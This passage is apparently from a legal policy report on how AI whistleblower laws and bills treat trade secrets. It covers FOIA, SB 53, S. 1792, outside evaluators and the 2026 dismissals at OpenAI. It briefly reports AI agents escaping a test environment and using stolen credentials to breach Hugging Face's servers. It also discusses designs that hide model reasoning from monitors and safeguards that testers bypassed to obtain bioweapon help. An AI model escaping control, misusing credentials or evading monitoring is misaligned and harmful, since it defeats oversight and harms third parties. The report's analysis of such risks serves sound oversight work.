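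A letter to a member of Congress has less protection than one to an agency. Section 1905 does not mention members of Congress, and the Constitution protects them from prosecution and lawsuits over what they say in debates and hearings. A senator who read out a developer's training method in a hearing would probably face no penalty in court. FOIA doesn't apply to Congress, so a rival could not use it to get a copy of the letter, but the letter's secrecy would depend mainly on the senator's discretion and the chamber's rules.

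A letter sent to one branch of government can also end up in another. The OpenAI employees' complaint to the SEC reached Senator Grassley's office. The complaint was about contracts, but if it had included a design detail, his office would have received that too.

The criminal ban in Section 1905 binds only people working for the federal government. An employee could keep her DTSA immunity when she gives a trade secret to a city official to report a violation, even though the ban does not cover that official. Whether a rival could then obtain the document through a records request would depend on the state's public-records law. Many of these laws exempt trade secrets, but the exemptions vary.

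If one federal agency passes a report to another, section 1905 binds the officials at both. The danger comes mostly from more people having copies and reading them. Pesticide law, for example, lets the EPA share product formulas with any federal agency it consults, and reveal them at a public hearing if its duties require it.

Contractors are a bigger gap. An agency might want outside biologists to judge whether the model's answers would help someone make a weapon. Section 1905 covers private-sector employees on one official exchange programme, but it doesn't mention ordinary contractors. In pesticide law, Congress made it a crime for contractors, as well as government employees, to wrongfully disclose confidential data. Without a similar rule for AI, an agency would have to rely on NDAs with the experts it hires.

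A secret can also come out when an agency acts on a report. GAO found that the SEC, the tax authority, the workplace safety agency and the FTC all offer some form of confidentiality, mainly to protect the identity of the person reporting. The FTC warns people who report confidentially that their name and the text of their complaint may come out in certain enforcement proceedings. An agency can ask a judge to seal technical details, but only if it notices that they need sealing.

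### California's exemption for employee reports

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exempts three kinds of document from the state's Public Records Act: reports of critical safety incidents, developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, and reports that employees make under the bill's whistleblower provisions. If the safety tester's report to the state's Attorney General falls under those provisions, a rival or journalist cannot use the act to get it.

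The California constitution requires the legislature to give reasons when it limits public access to government records. In SB 53, the legislature's stated reason was that the exempted documents might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. It did not mention trade secrets in that explanation, although the exemption also benefits companies.

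The exemption covers employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes the tester. It doesn't expressly cover a report from an engineer with other duties who discovers the same problem and relies on section 1102.5 instead, so that report would need some other exemption.

The Attorney General may also send an employee's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The Attorney General must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but may still send the report. Once a federal agency has a copy, FOIA governs requests for it. SB 53 sets no penalty for a state official who leaks a report.

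From January 1, 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information about employees' reports, leaving out anything that would compromise a trade secret or an employee's confidentiality. Readers may be able to tell from the summary whether employees are using the law, but they probably won't be able to judge how well the Attorney General handled any particular warning.

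### Mistakes and break-ins

These rules help little if an agency publishes a secret by accident, as the FDA did with Unithroid, a thyroid drug made by Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals. The agency posted trade secrets from the company's drug application on the FDA website, including details of how the company made the drug, according to internetcases' *Drug company can sue FDA for posting trade secrets online*. In 2005, the federal appeals court in Washington allowed the company to sue the FDA for damages, reversing a judge who had dismissed those claims.

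Hackers have also stolen company information from a regulator. The SEC alleged that Oleksandr Ieremenko, a Ukrainian, broke into its electronic filing system, EDGAR, in 2016 and took companies' earnings results before the companies announced them. Traders used the results to buy and sell shares ahead of at least 157 announcements between May and October of that year, making at least $4.1 million. The SEC made the breach public in September 2017, as Fortune's *SEC Hack Possibly Used for Insider Trading Rattles Wall Street* (2017) reported.

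The EDGAR thieves had only a short time to profit, because the companies were about to publish the results. A thief who stole an unpublished training method could use it for months. An office that collected reports about every frontier developer would also be an attractive target for spies, since one break-in could reveal weaknesses in several companies' models.

The FDA's mistake and the EDGAR hack both exposed information that companies had filed themselves, not information from whistleblowers' reports. Companies already accept the risk of a leak whenever they file secrets with an agency.

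The size of the risk depends heavily on what the employee sends. Suppose a design detail gives a developer a head start worth $150 million, and a report to an agency adds a 1 in 500 chance that a rival will get it. The expected loss is $300,000, which is small compared with the harm a biological weapon could do. Nobody knows the real chance of a leak, and it would be higher if a foreign state were targeting the agency. The potential loss would be much larger for a full set of model weights, but a tester doesn't need to send those to show that a model failed a test.

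### How other regulators handle secrets

Pesticide law is a useful model because it treats safety findings differently from manufacturing methods. The EPA may release health, safety and environmental data to the public even if they reveal a trade secret. It generally has to withhold manufacturing and quality-control processes, but may release those too if it finds this necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. It may not give the data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies unless the company that submitted them agrees.

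A similar rule for AI might let an agency publish the tester's scores and withhold the design details. The agency would need to treat the prompts separately, because publishing them could help someone misuse the model. The Supreme Court noted in *Monsanto* that publishing safety data lets outsiders check the agency's decisions. If everything in the tester's report stayed secret, the public could not find out that an official had read it and done nothing.

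Drug regulation puts more emphasis on procedure. Skadden's *Protecting Trade Secrets Disclosed To The FDA* (2018) explains that the FDA can decide to release information a company has marked as secret, and the company then has five working days to object. Information also loses its trade secret status at the agency ten years after the company submits it. Most AI training methods would probably lose their commercial value within ten years, so a developer would lose little from the same limit.

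Nuclear regulators have relied on confidentiality to get information they might not otherwise receive. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a campaign group wanted safety reports that a nuclear industry body had voluntarily given to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The appeals court in Washington ruled that an agency could withhold commercial information submitted voluntarily if the source did not normally make it public. The Supreme Court later replaced this separate test for voluntary submissions with the single test in *Argus Leader*. The practical argument for confidentiality still applies to AI, since a developer will volunteer less if it expects an agency to publish its safety reports.

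### Where an AI employee could send a report

California's Attorney General is the clearest choice for the safety tester, because SB 53 names that office as a recipient and exempts her report from public-records requests. The SEC lets people seeking an award report anonymously through a lawyer, but it would suit her only if her company had misled investors. SB 53 also protects reports to "a federal authority", but it doesn't specify which one or require any federal agency to set up a secure channel.

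The Institute for Law & AI has proposed that Congress create a formal reporting process, ideally at an agency that already handles sensitive information about AI security. Before SB 53 passed, it suggested the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which was then responsible for collecting reports from frontier developers. The institute thinks a government channel could ease companies' worries about trade secrets, especially if it were the only channel the law protected. Fewer people would then see the secrets, but an employee who wrote to the wrong office would lose her protection. Congress removed that problem from the federal immunity in 2016.

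The law could also protect reports to several agencies but require employees to send the most sensitive attachments through one secure system. California already has part of such a system. SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to let large developers confidentially submit summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, and to limit access to reports about internal use to staff who need to see them. Employees may use the state's whistleblower hotline, which is adequate for a first warning but poorly suited to sending design details. The state could let them use the developers' confidential system as well.

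## Can an employee describe a danger without giving away a secret?

An employee can usually describe a danger without giving away a secret. To judge whether a model is dangerous, an official needs to know how it behaved and what the company did about it. Rivals mostly want to know how to build the model, and a warning loses little by leaving that out. Leaving it out is much harder when the danger comes from the design itself, as it may have in a dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026.

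### What an official needs and what a rival wants

No statute ranks information by how useful it would be to each of them, but a rough ranking isn't difficult:

| Material | Value to an official | Value to a rival | What a first report could contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights and code | Low | Very high | The model's name and version |
| Design and training methods | Usually low, but high if the design causes the danger | High | The effect of the design on safety |
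| Test results | High | Low for scores, higher for full logs | Scores and a short account of the test |
| Incidents | High | Low, though an unfixed security hole would help attackers | What happened, when, and who knew |
| Broken safety promises | High | Almost none | The promise and the evidence that the company broke it |

A model's weights are the easiest secret to leave out of a disclosure. An official can't learn anything by looking at billions of numbers, and running the model takes expensive hardware and skilled staff. An agency that wants to test a model would do better to ask the developer for access on the developer's own computers.

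Test scores reveal little to a competitor, although results for an unreleased model may show what it can do and suggest when it will launch. In September 2026 the public learned that OpenAI had shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed the company's own safety tests. Rivals could adjust their plans in response, but they didn't learn any method they could copy.

A company can also describe an incident in some detail without helping its competitors much. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR released a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

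Months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises this account from a letter by members of Congress, who took it from The New York Times. If the account is accurate, either employee could have described the whole problem to a regulator in two sentences without revealing a technical secret, and a warning at that point would have been more useful than a report after the break-in.

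Two sentences would not prove anything, because an official has to consider that the employee might be mistaken or hold a grudge. The best substitute for handing over documents is telling the official how to find them, by giving the name and date of the test, the names of the people who saw the results and the title of the file. The official can then ask the company for that file.

A general question to an AI company can produce little information. On August 10, 2026, Representative Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent security lapses. Both companies provided less than the members requested, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). The lawmakers later complained that OpenAI's reply had not mentioned the two employees' warnings.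 If Casar had known about the warnings in August, he could have asked for them specifically.

But a precise question helps only if the company has to answer it. A member of Congress acting alone cannot compel a company to hand over records, and an agency may not be able to either if it has no suspected violation to investigate. In that situation, telling them which document to request may help much less than giving them the document.

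### The three items in the biological-weapon report

The safety tester can send the scores. Suppose the new model gave useful help on 60 of 100 dangerous questions, and the company's previous model did so on 10. An official can then see that the risk has grown. The tester should also explain how answers were judged useful. She should report how well people did with an ordinary search engine too, because a score of 60 is much less alarming if a search engine gives the same help.

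Instead of sending all the prompts, she could report how many there were, which stages of making a weapon they covered, and how long it took to find wording that got past the safeguards. Fewer people could repeat the trick if it took an expert three weeks than if it took a beginner ten minutes. The official may want a few samples so that government biologists can check the answers, and the employee could offer to send those through a secure channel.

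The tester can leave the details of the model's design out of the first message. The official needs to know what those details imply, such as that the safeguards fail for a reason the company cannot fix before launch. The tester can state that conclusion, add that an internal document explains it, and wait to be asked for more.

If the company plans to release the model in a week, an agency that spends four days deciding whom to assign and another four asking for details will be too late. The less time there is, the more reason she has to include samples, and perhaps the design detail, from the start.

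The tester may also misjudge what is valuable. She is an expert on safety, and a competitor might learn something from a number that looks harmless to her, such as how much of the training data the company filtered. And leaving out the design detail doesn't protect her from a contract claim, since her NDA probably covers the scores too.

### How much she may take

An employee who copies far more than she needs can lose a legal defence that might otherwise have worked. The leading example is the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011). Mary Cafasso worked for a defence contractor and believed it was cheating the government out of rights to new inventions. After she learned the company was eliminating her job, she copied nearly eleven gigabytes of its files, or tens of thousands of pages. The files included trade secrets, confidential communications with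 lawyers, and a patent application under a government secrecy order.

Cafasso sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals bring cases over fraud against the government. The company countersued, saying she had broken her confidentiality agreement. She replied that public policy should excuse her because she had taken the files to expose fraud.

The judges saw some merit in such an exception but did not decide whether to adopt it. They wrote that even if it existed, it would not cover copying as "vast and indiscriminate" as Cafasso's. A whistleblower relying on it would have to explain why removing the documents was "reasonably necessary" to pursue her claim. Cafasso could not do so, and the company won its contract claim.

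The ruling seems right on the facts. If Cafasso's conduct had qualified, an employee could copy everything she had access to and make her NDA unenforceable by filing a lawsuit later. The ruling also helps a careful employee, because it suggests that a judge will look for a connection between the documents and the allegation. A tester who copies a four-page summary of results can explain why she needed each page, but an engineer who spends a few minutes downloading an AI developer's whole code repository can't.

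The necessity test is hard for an employee to follow because she often can't tell in advance which documents an investigator will want, and she can't go back for more once the company dismisses her. That pushes her towards taking too much. An official could reduce the pressure by promptly telling the company to preserve the records she has identified, if the agency has the power to do so. The tester's argument would also be weaker than Cafasso's in one respect, because Cafasso alleged fraud. If nobody had broken a law, a judge might ask what claim the documents were necessary for.

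### Jacob Coxon's warning

Jacob Coxon took the opposite approach and gave the public no technical detail. He quit his research job at Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, gave up his equity, and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that several people still working at Anthropic, including the researchers Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with him. Coxon also accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026).

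Neither report describes Coxon revealing a test result, an incident or a training method. He told people what insiders believe, and Anthropic itself warned of "existential risks to humanity" in its filing to sell shares to the public. None of this seems to be a trade secret. A nondisparagement agreement like the ones OpenAI used until 2024 could still have forbidden the accusation about gambling with lives.

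The warning contained little new information but had a large political effect. Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. Their proposals included a compulsory "kill switch" for AI systems, a pause on advanced AI and a new select committee. Coxon seems to have persuaded them that there was a problem without identifying a specific one to fix, since their proposals differed so much. The senior Democrat on one committee, speaking anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

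More detail might not have changed what Congress did. Republican leaders showed no sign of urgency, and the House had only four more days in session before the November election. Coxon's warning did help prompt officials to ask questions. The speaker of the New York City Council invited him to testify at an October 5 hearing with representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Three of the companies had agreed to appear after the speaker's office warned that it could subpoena them.

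A general warning can therefore be enough for a legislator who is deciding whether AI needs more attention. But the safety tester wants an official to decide whether to press one company to delay one model, and for that the official needs at least her scores.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three members of its safety staff, the researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni and the programme manager Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the three had allegedly given company details to an outside group that tests AI models, and that some of the material concerned how OpenAI's systems are built (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information*). Nobody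 has reported that they went to a regulator.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relies on The Wall Street Journal, gave a fuller account later that month. It traces the investigation to a September press article about OpenAI's Astra model. The article described a design that reportedly improved performance while making the model's reasoning less visible to humans, and OpenAI reportedly looked for the source. Its security team reportedly asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing design details to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research.

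The security team reportedly found that the three had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt. This is weak evidence of a leak, because careful people use that setting as well as people who are leaking secrets, and it may have erased messages that would have cleared the three.

The three published their answer on October 8, in a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny that they were the source for the article on Astra and write that they do not know who was. Each also explained their own conduct, in the letter or in posts on X:

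- **Korbak** was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He said the company told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him over the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and the letter adds that he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing.
- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed, believed that senior staff supported the work, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.
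- **Wang** said OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. The letter explains that she had received access for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she reported this to the executive within minutes.

OpenAI replied on October 9 that an investigation had found that the dismissed employees "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. The company also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It did not describe any of the violations or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

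On October 29, twenty House Democrats, including Casar, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked what the three, whom they called "apparent whistleblowers," had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by November 13.

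The lawmakers wrote as if OpenAI had fired the three for sharing information with an outside safety group. That is an allegation too, and the three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed them and cited the handling of information. Neither side has publicly established what information, if any, left the company or whether it included a trade secret.

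The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Balesni could have removed everything he thought was sensitive, and OpenAI could still have sincerely believed that he left something in. If an employee does the redacting, the company has to trust her judgment about what a rival could use. Leaving the redacting to the company means that everyone else has to trust its judgment about what the public needs to know.

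OpenAI may have a good reason for giving so few specifics, because describing a leaked secret precisely would spread it further. But if the remaining employees don't know which conversation got three colleagues fired, their safest course is to avoid all conversations of that kind. OpenAI had also fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He disputed the allegation, saying he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

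An employee would have less legal protection if she went to METR or Redwood than if she went to the government. They are neither public officials nor attorneys, so the DTSA immunity would not cover a trade secret she gave them, even to report a crime.

### When the design is the danger

Many advanced models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers and other AI systems read this text to catch a model that is planning to cheat or deceive, and researchers call a model "monitorable" if this works well. A design that improves performance but hides more of the reasoning would be both a commercial advantage and a safety problem. An employee could not fully explain the problem to an official without describing the design.

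No one has proven that this happened at OpenAI, but people other than those it dismissed also worry about monitoring. Korbak and colleagues write that the industry does not yet know how to safely develop and deploy models it cannot monitor. They also quote OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who has publicly called this kind of monitoring "fragile" and said it is getting worse.

An employee in this position can still divide what she knows. Suppose she has run the same check on two models. Reading the old model's reasoning caught 90% of the misbehaviour that testers had planted, and reading the new model's caught 40%. She could report any of the following:

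- **The effect.** Monitoring has become much less reliable. This helps an official a great deal and a rival hardly at all.
- **The trade-off.** The company accepted worse monitoring in return for better performance. This is more valuable to a rival than it looks, because a competitor that knows an approach works can spend money on it with much less fear of failure.
- **The mechanism.** This is how the design works, and a rival would want it most.

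An official who knows only the effect could ask the company how it now monitors its models and whether it will delay a release until it has a better method. But without knowing the mechanism, she may be unable to tell whether another form of monitoring would work, and she would struggle to draft a rule that stops the dangerous practice without restricting harmless designs. Carefully separating the effect from the mechanism can delay when the government has to see the secret and limit how many officials see it, but it can't always keep the secret inside the company.

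Secrecy from rivals may also serve safety in this case. The three researchers write that the article on Astra undermined their own work on limits that would apply across companies. They do not explain how, but one likely reason is that competitors who hear that a harder-to-monitor design performs better will want one too. An employee worried about such a design would therefore have a safety reason, as well as a legal one, to tell an official privately rather than go to the press.

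Companies could easily overuse this argument. Nearly everything a model does results from its design and training, so a developer could describe almost any failure as inseparable from its secrets. The argument deserves weight only when an official would need to know the cause of a failure to act on it. That is probably a small share of cases, and the biological-weapon example isn't one of them, because the scores show the danger without an explanation of the cause.

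### Letting evaluators in under contract

A developer can also show its secrets to an outside evaluator. Disclosure with the owner's consent is not misappropriation, and a contract can require the evaluator to keep what it learns confidential. The evaluator may then examine both the design and the danger and publish a conclusion that leaves the design out.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI made arrangements of this kind in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI described its arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope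 and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

The dismissed researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their firing as a reason to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors. The November announcement shows that the work with METR continued, but not whether METR has as much access as the researchers had hoped.

A right to redact can work well in the hard case. An evaluator might write that a new model's reasoning is much harder to monitor, give the detection rates, and explain the cause in a paragraph that the company removes. Readers would still get the warning without the mechanism. But the company could also remove the detection rates if it considered them confidential, so much depends on how narrowly the contract defines what the company may cut. It would help if evaluators could always say that the company had redacted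 something and whether the redaction hid anything that affected their conclusion.

Delaying a report by a month may be reasonable if the company is fixing a security hole, but the same delay would make a report on next week's release useless to anyone trying to influence that release.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Their access is comparable, but a bank examiner works for the government and has legal powers, and the bank cannot end the arrangement because it dislikes a report. An evaluator's access depends on an agreement with the company it is judging. Even without pressure, an evaluator that hopes to get access to next year's model has some reason to soften its criticism of this year's.

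An evaluator also can't report what it doesn't know to look for, and employees often know where the dangers are. The dispute at OpenAI was at least partly about what employees may tell outsiders the company has invited in, and the dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations. An access agreement could do this by letting any employee answer an embedded evaluator's questions about safety, and raise concerns the evaluator hasn't asked about, without getting approval for each conversation. The company would risk little by allowing this, because the evaluator would already owe it a duty of confidentiality.

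## How do the AI whistleblower laws and bills treat confidential information?

California and New York already give some protection from retaliation to employees who warn the government about a danger that breaks no law, and bills in Congress would extend similar protection to the rest of the country. But none of these laws or bills expressly protects an employee from a trade secret claim. They protect someone who reports a model's test scores much better than someone who also has to reveal how the model works.

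### Where the measures stand

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main whistleblower section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), applies only to frontier developers. New York relies on section 740 of its Labor Law, which covers employers in every industry and, since January 2022, has protected employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls New York the exception among the states, though Illinois also protects reports of such dangers.

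The main federal proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S. 1792. Senator Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it on May 15, 2025, and it went to the health, education and labour committee. A year later, its House companion bill had made no recorded progress, according to Bill Sponsor's legislation-tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025).

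In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider this the proposal's best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass. Congress was still working on that bill on December 3, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). The amendment will become law only if the final version includes it.

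Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a much broader proposal on June 4, 2026, *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). Section 113 would protect AI whistleblowers. Many observers expected the draft to fail in committee or in the full House, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

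On July 23 the two sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would give frontier developers safety and reporting duties, but none of its nine sections deals with whistleblowers (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that a co-sponsor wanted a committee to take up the bill in September. That month LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

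| | SB 53 (California) | Section 740 (New York) | S. 1792 (the defence-bill amendment is nearly identical) | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | In force | Proposed | Discussion draft |
| Who is covered | Frontier developers' employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and many independent contractors, in any industry | Current and former employees and independent contractors, in any industry | Same as S. 1792 |
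| What qualifies if no law was broken | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI | Possibly a substantial and specific danger, through a cross-reference |
| Who may receive the report | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, managers and some colleagues | A supervisor or a public body, usually the supervisor first | Regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, managers and some colleagues | Same as S. 1792 |
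| Contracts | A developer may not make or enforce one that prevents a protected report | No express rule | Cannot waive or alter the employee's rights | Same as S. 1792 |
| Trade secrets in the whistleblower provision | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, but the disclosure must be a "lawful act" | Same as S. 1792 |

### Contracts that block a report

SB 53 has the strongest rule on contracts. A frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. A developer therefore breaks the law by adopting an NDA that bars such reports, even if it never enforces the NDA. The law also forbids contracts that stop a covered employee from reporting violations under section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower statute.

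S. 1792 and the Great American AI Act draft contain non-waiver clauses. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, a piece for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock and Arnold (2025) conclude that the clause in S. 1792 clearly makes an NDA unenforceable against a protected disclosure. But an employer that left the old wording in its NDAs would face no penalty, even if that wording discouraged people from reporting.

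New York's section 740 has no express rule on contracts, but an employee there could cite it as evidence of a public policy against enforcing her NDA. The safety tester's lawyer would have a harder time finding such a statute in most other states.

SB 53 also requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights, either with a permanent workplace notice or in writing at least once a year. This notice could be more useful to the tester than the one the DTSA requires, because she would learn that she may report a danger as well as a violation. Large frontier developers must also let covered employees report problems anonymously inside the company, and must send the employee monthly updates on the investigation. Directors and officers see the reports at least quarterly, except any that accuse them personally.

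If the developer retaliates, a covered employee can ask a court for a temporary order while her case continues. The judge must consider whether the developer's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. At trial, she must show that her report contributed to the developer's decision to punish her. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons anyway.

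### The biological-weapon case under each text

The safety tester probably qualifies under SB 53, because the law covers employees whose job is to assess this kind of danger. According to Gantt, a Harvard law student who has compared SB 53 with S. 1792, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come from one of a few kinds of behaviour, including expert-level help with biological weapons. She needs reasonable cause to believe that her information shows such a danger, and her test scores could give her that.

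An engineer who came across the same scores by accident would probably have to rely on section 1102.5, and would need to suspect a violation. So two people could send the Attorney General the same warning and have different protection because of their job descriptions.

The tester's position is also fairly good if her report includes the detail of the model's design. Section 1107.1 protects her for disclosing "information" and, unlike section 1102.5, has no exemption for employers that act against employees over trade secrets. The company would therefore struggle to justify firing her for including a trade secret in the report. It might still sue her, since SB 53 does not mention immunity and a state cannot override a federal trade secret claim.

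She could argue against that claim too. Misappropriation of this kind depends on a duty of secrecy, and California forbids her employer to use a contract to stop her from telling the Attorney General about the danger, so she could say she owed no duty to keep the secret from that office. The company would answer that Congress wrote its own whistleblower exception and limited it to suspected violations. This is a reading of the two statutes, and a judge could reject it.

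If the tester worked in New York, section 740 would cover her report regardless of whether 50 people might die. She would normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body, which gives the company a chance to fix the problem without officials seeing its secrets. The statute makes exceptions, including one for an employee who reasonably believes that her supervisor already knows and will not act. The tester's managers have seen the results and plan to release the model anyway, so she could probably use that exception.

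S. 1792 and the nearly identical defence-bill amendment would also cover the danger, but S. 1792 would require the tester to reasonably believe that the company had failed "to appropriately respond" to it. She could easily meet that condition if her managers did nothing. But suppose they added a filter that blocks the most obvious questions, and she can get around it in ten minutes. The company would call the filter an appropriate response, and the bill does not define the term.

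The Great American AI Act draft is harder to interpret. It defines an "AI violation" as a violation of federal law, and the tester has none to report. But it also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the whistleblower law for federal employees, one of which covers substantial and specific dangers. The tester could argue that this cross-reference means the draft also protects disclosures about those dangers.

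Her employer could cite the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, which describes the provision as protecting reports of violations of federal AI law and does not mention dangers. The employer could also argue that the cross-referenced law is about government staff. But the provision is about private employers, so ignoring the cross-reference for that reason would leave it with no effect, and judges usually avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless. Her argument is therefore decent, but an employee should not have to follow a cross-reference into another statute to find out whether she may report a possible mass killing.

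### Could a federal law weaken California's protection?

The Great American AI Act draft covers far more workers than California's SB 53, but it gives less clear protection to reports of dangers that break no law. As Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out, it also leaves out the notice to employees and the anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) is therefore only partly accurate in presenting the draft as raising leading state whistleblower laws to a national standard.

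For three years, the draft would also stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still enforce New York's section 740 and California's section 1102.5 because they apply to employers generally. SB 53's whistleblower section might not be enforceable, because a developer could argue that it belongs to a law about model development. California could reply that the section concerns how companies treat their staff. If the developer won, the safety tester's clear right to report a catastrophic danger might become uncertain.

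The FRONTIER Act would override new state obligations on catastrophic risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, but not on whistleblowing, so a California employee could probably still report a catastrophic danger. SB 53 also protects reports that a developer has broken the law's own safety rules, but that protection would do little if Congress displaced those rules.

The federal bill would partly make up for this by creating duties of its own. Large developers would have to follow a published safety framework that met federal minimum requirements. If the tester's company broke its framework by releasing the model, she would be reporting a suspected violation of federal law, and the DTSA immunity could then cover a trade secret in her report. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so the government could act on her warning.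 Yet the summary shows no protection for the employees most likely to know that such a model exists.

### A chatbot that worsens psychosis

Many serious dangers from AI fall below SB 53's threshold. Gantt gives the example of a chatbot that encourages emotional attachment and contributes to psychotic episodes. Suppose a researcher at a frontier developer studies a sample of conversations and estimates that the company's chatbot has reinforced the delusions of 400 users, 60 of whom were hospitalized. The company reads the study and does not change the chatbot.

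SB 53 would not treat this as a catastrophic risk. More than 50 people may have suffered serious harm, but in separate conversations, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws count only harm from a single incident. The chatbot's behaviour is also unlike the kinds SB 53 lists, such as helping to make weapons or escaping its developer's control. The researcher might not be a covered employee either, if his job is to study user wellbeing and doesn't involve critical safety incidents.

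In New York he would have a good claim, because section 740 protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health. The company would probably say that 400 people are a tiny share of its users and that many of them would have become ill anyway. He would only have to show that his belief was reasonable, not prove the company wrong. His case would be stronger if he had compared these users with similar people who did not use the chatbot.

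S. 1792 expressly covers dangers to public health, and Gantt thinks this case would certainly qualify. The danger does seem to qualify, but Gantt seems too confident that the researcher would be protected, because that would also depend on how the company responded. If the chatbot now suggested a break after two hours, for example, a judge might have to decide whether that response was appropriate.

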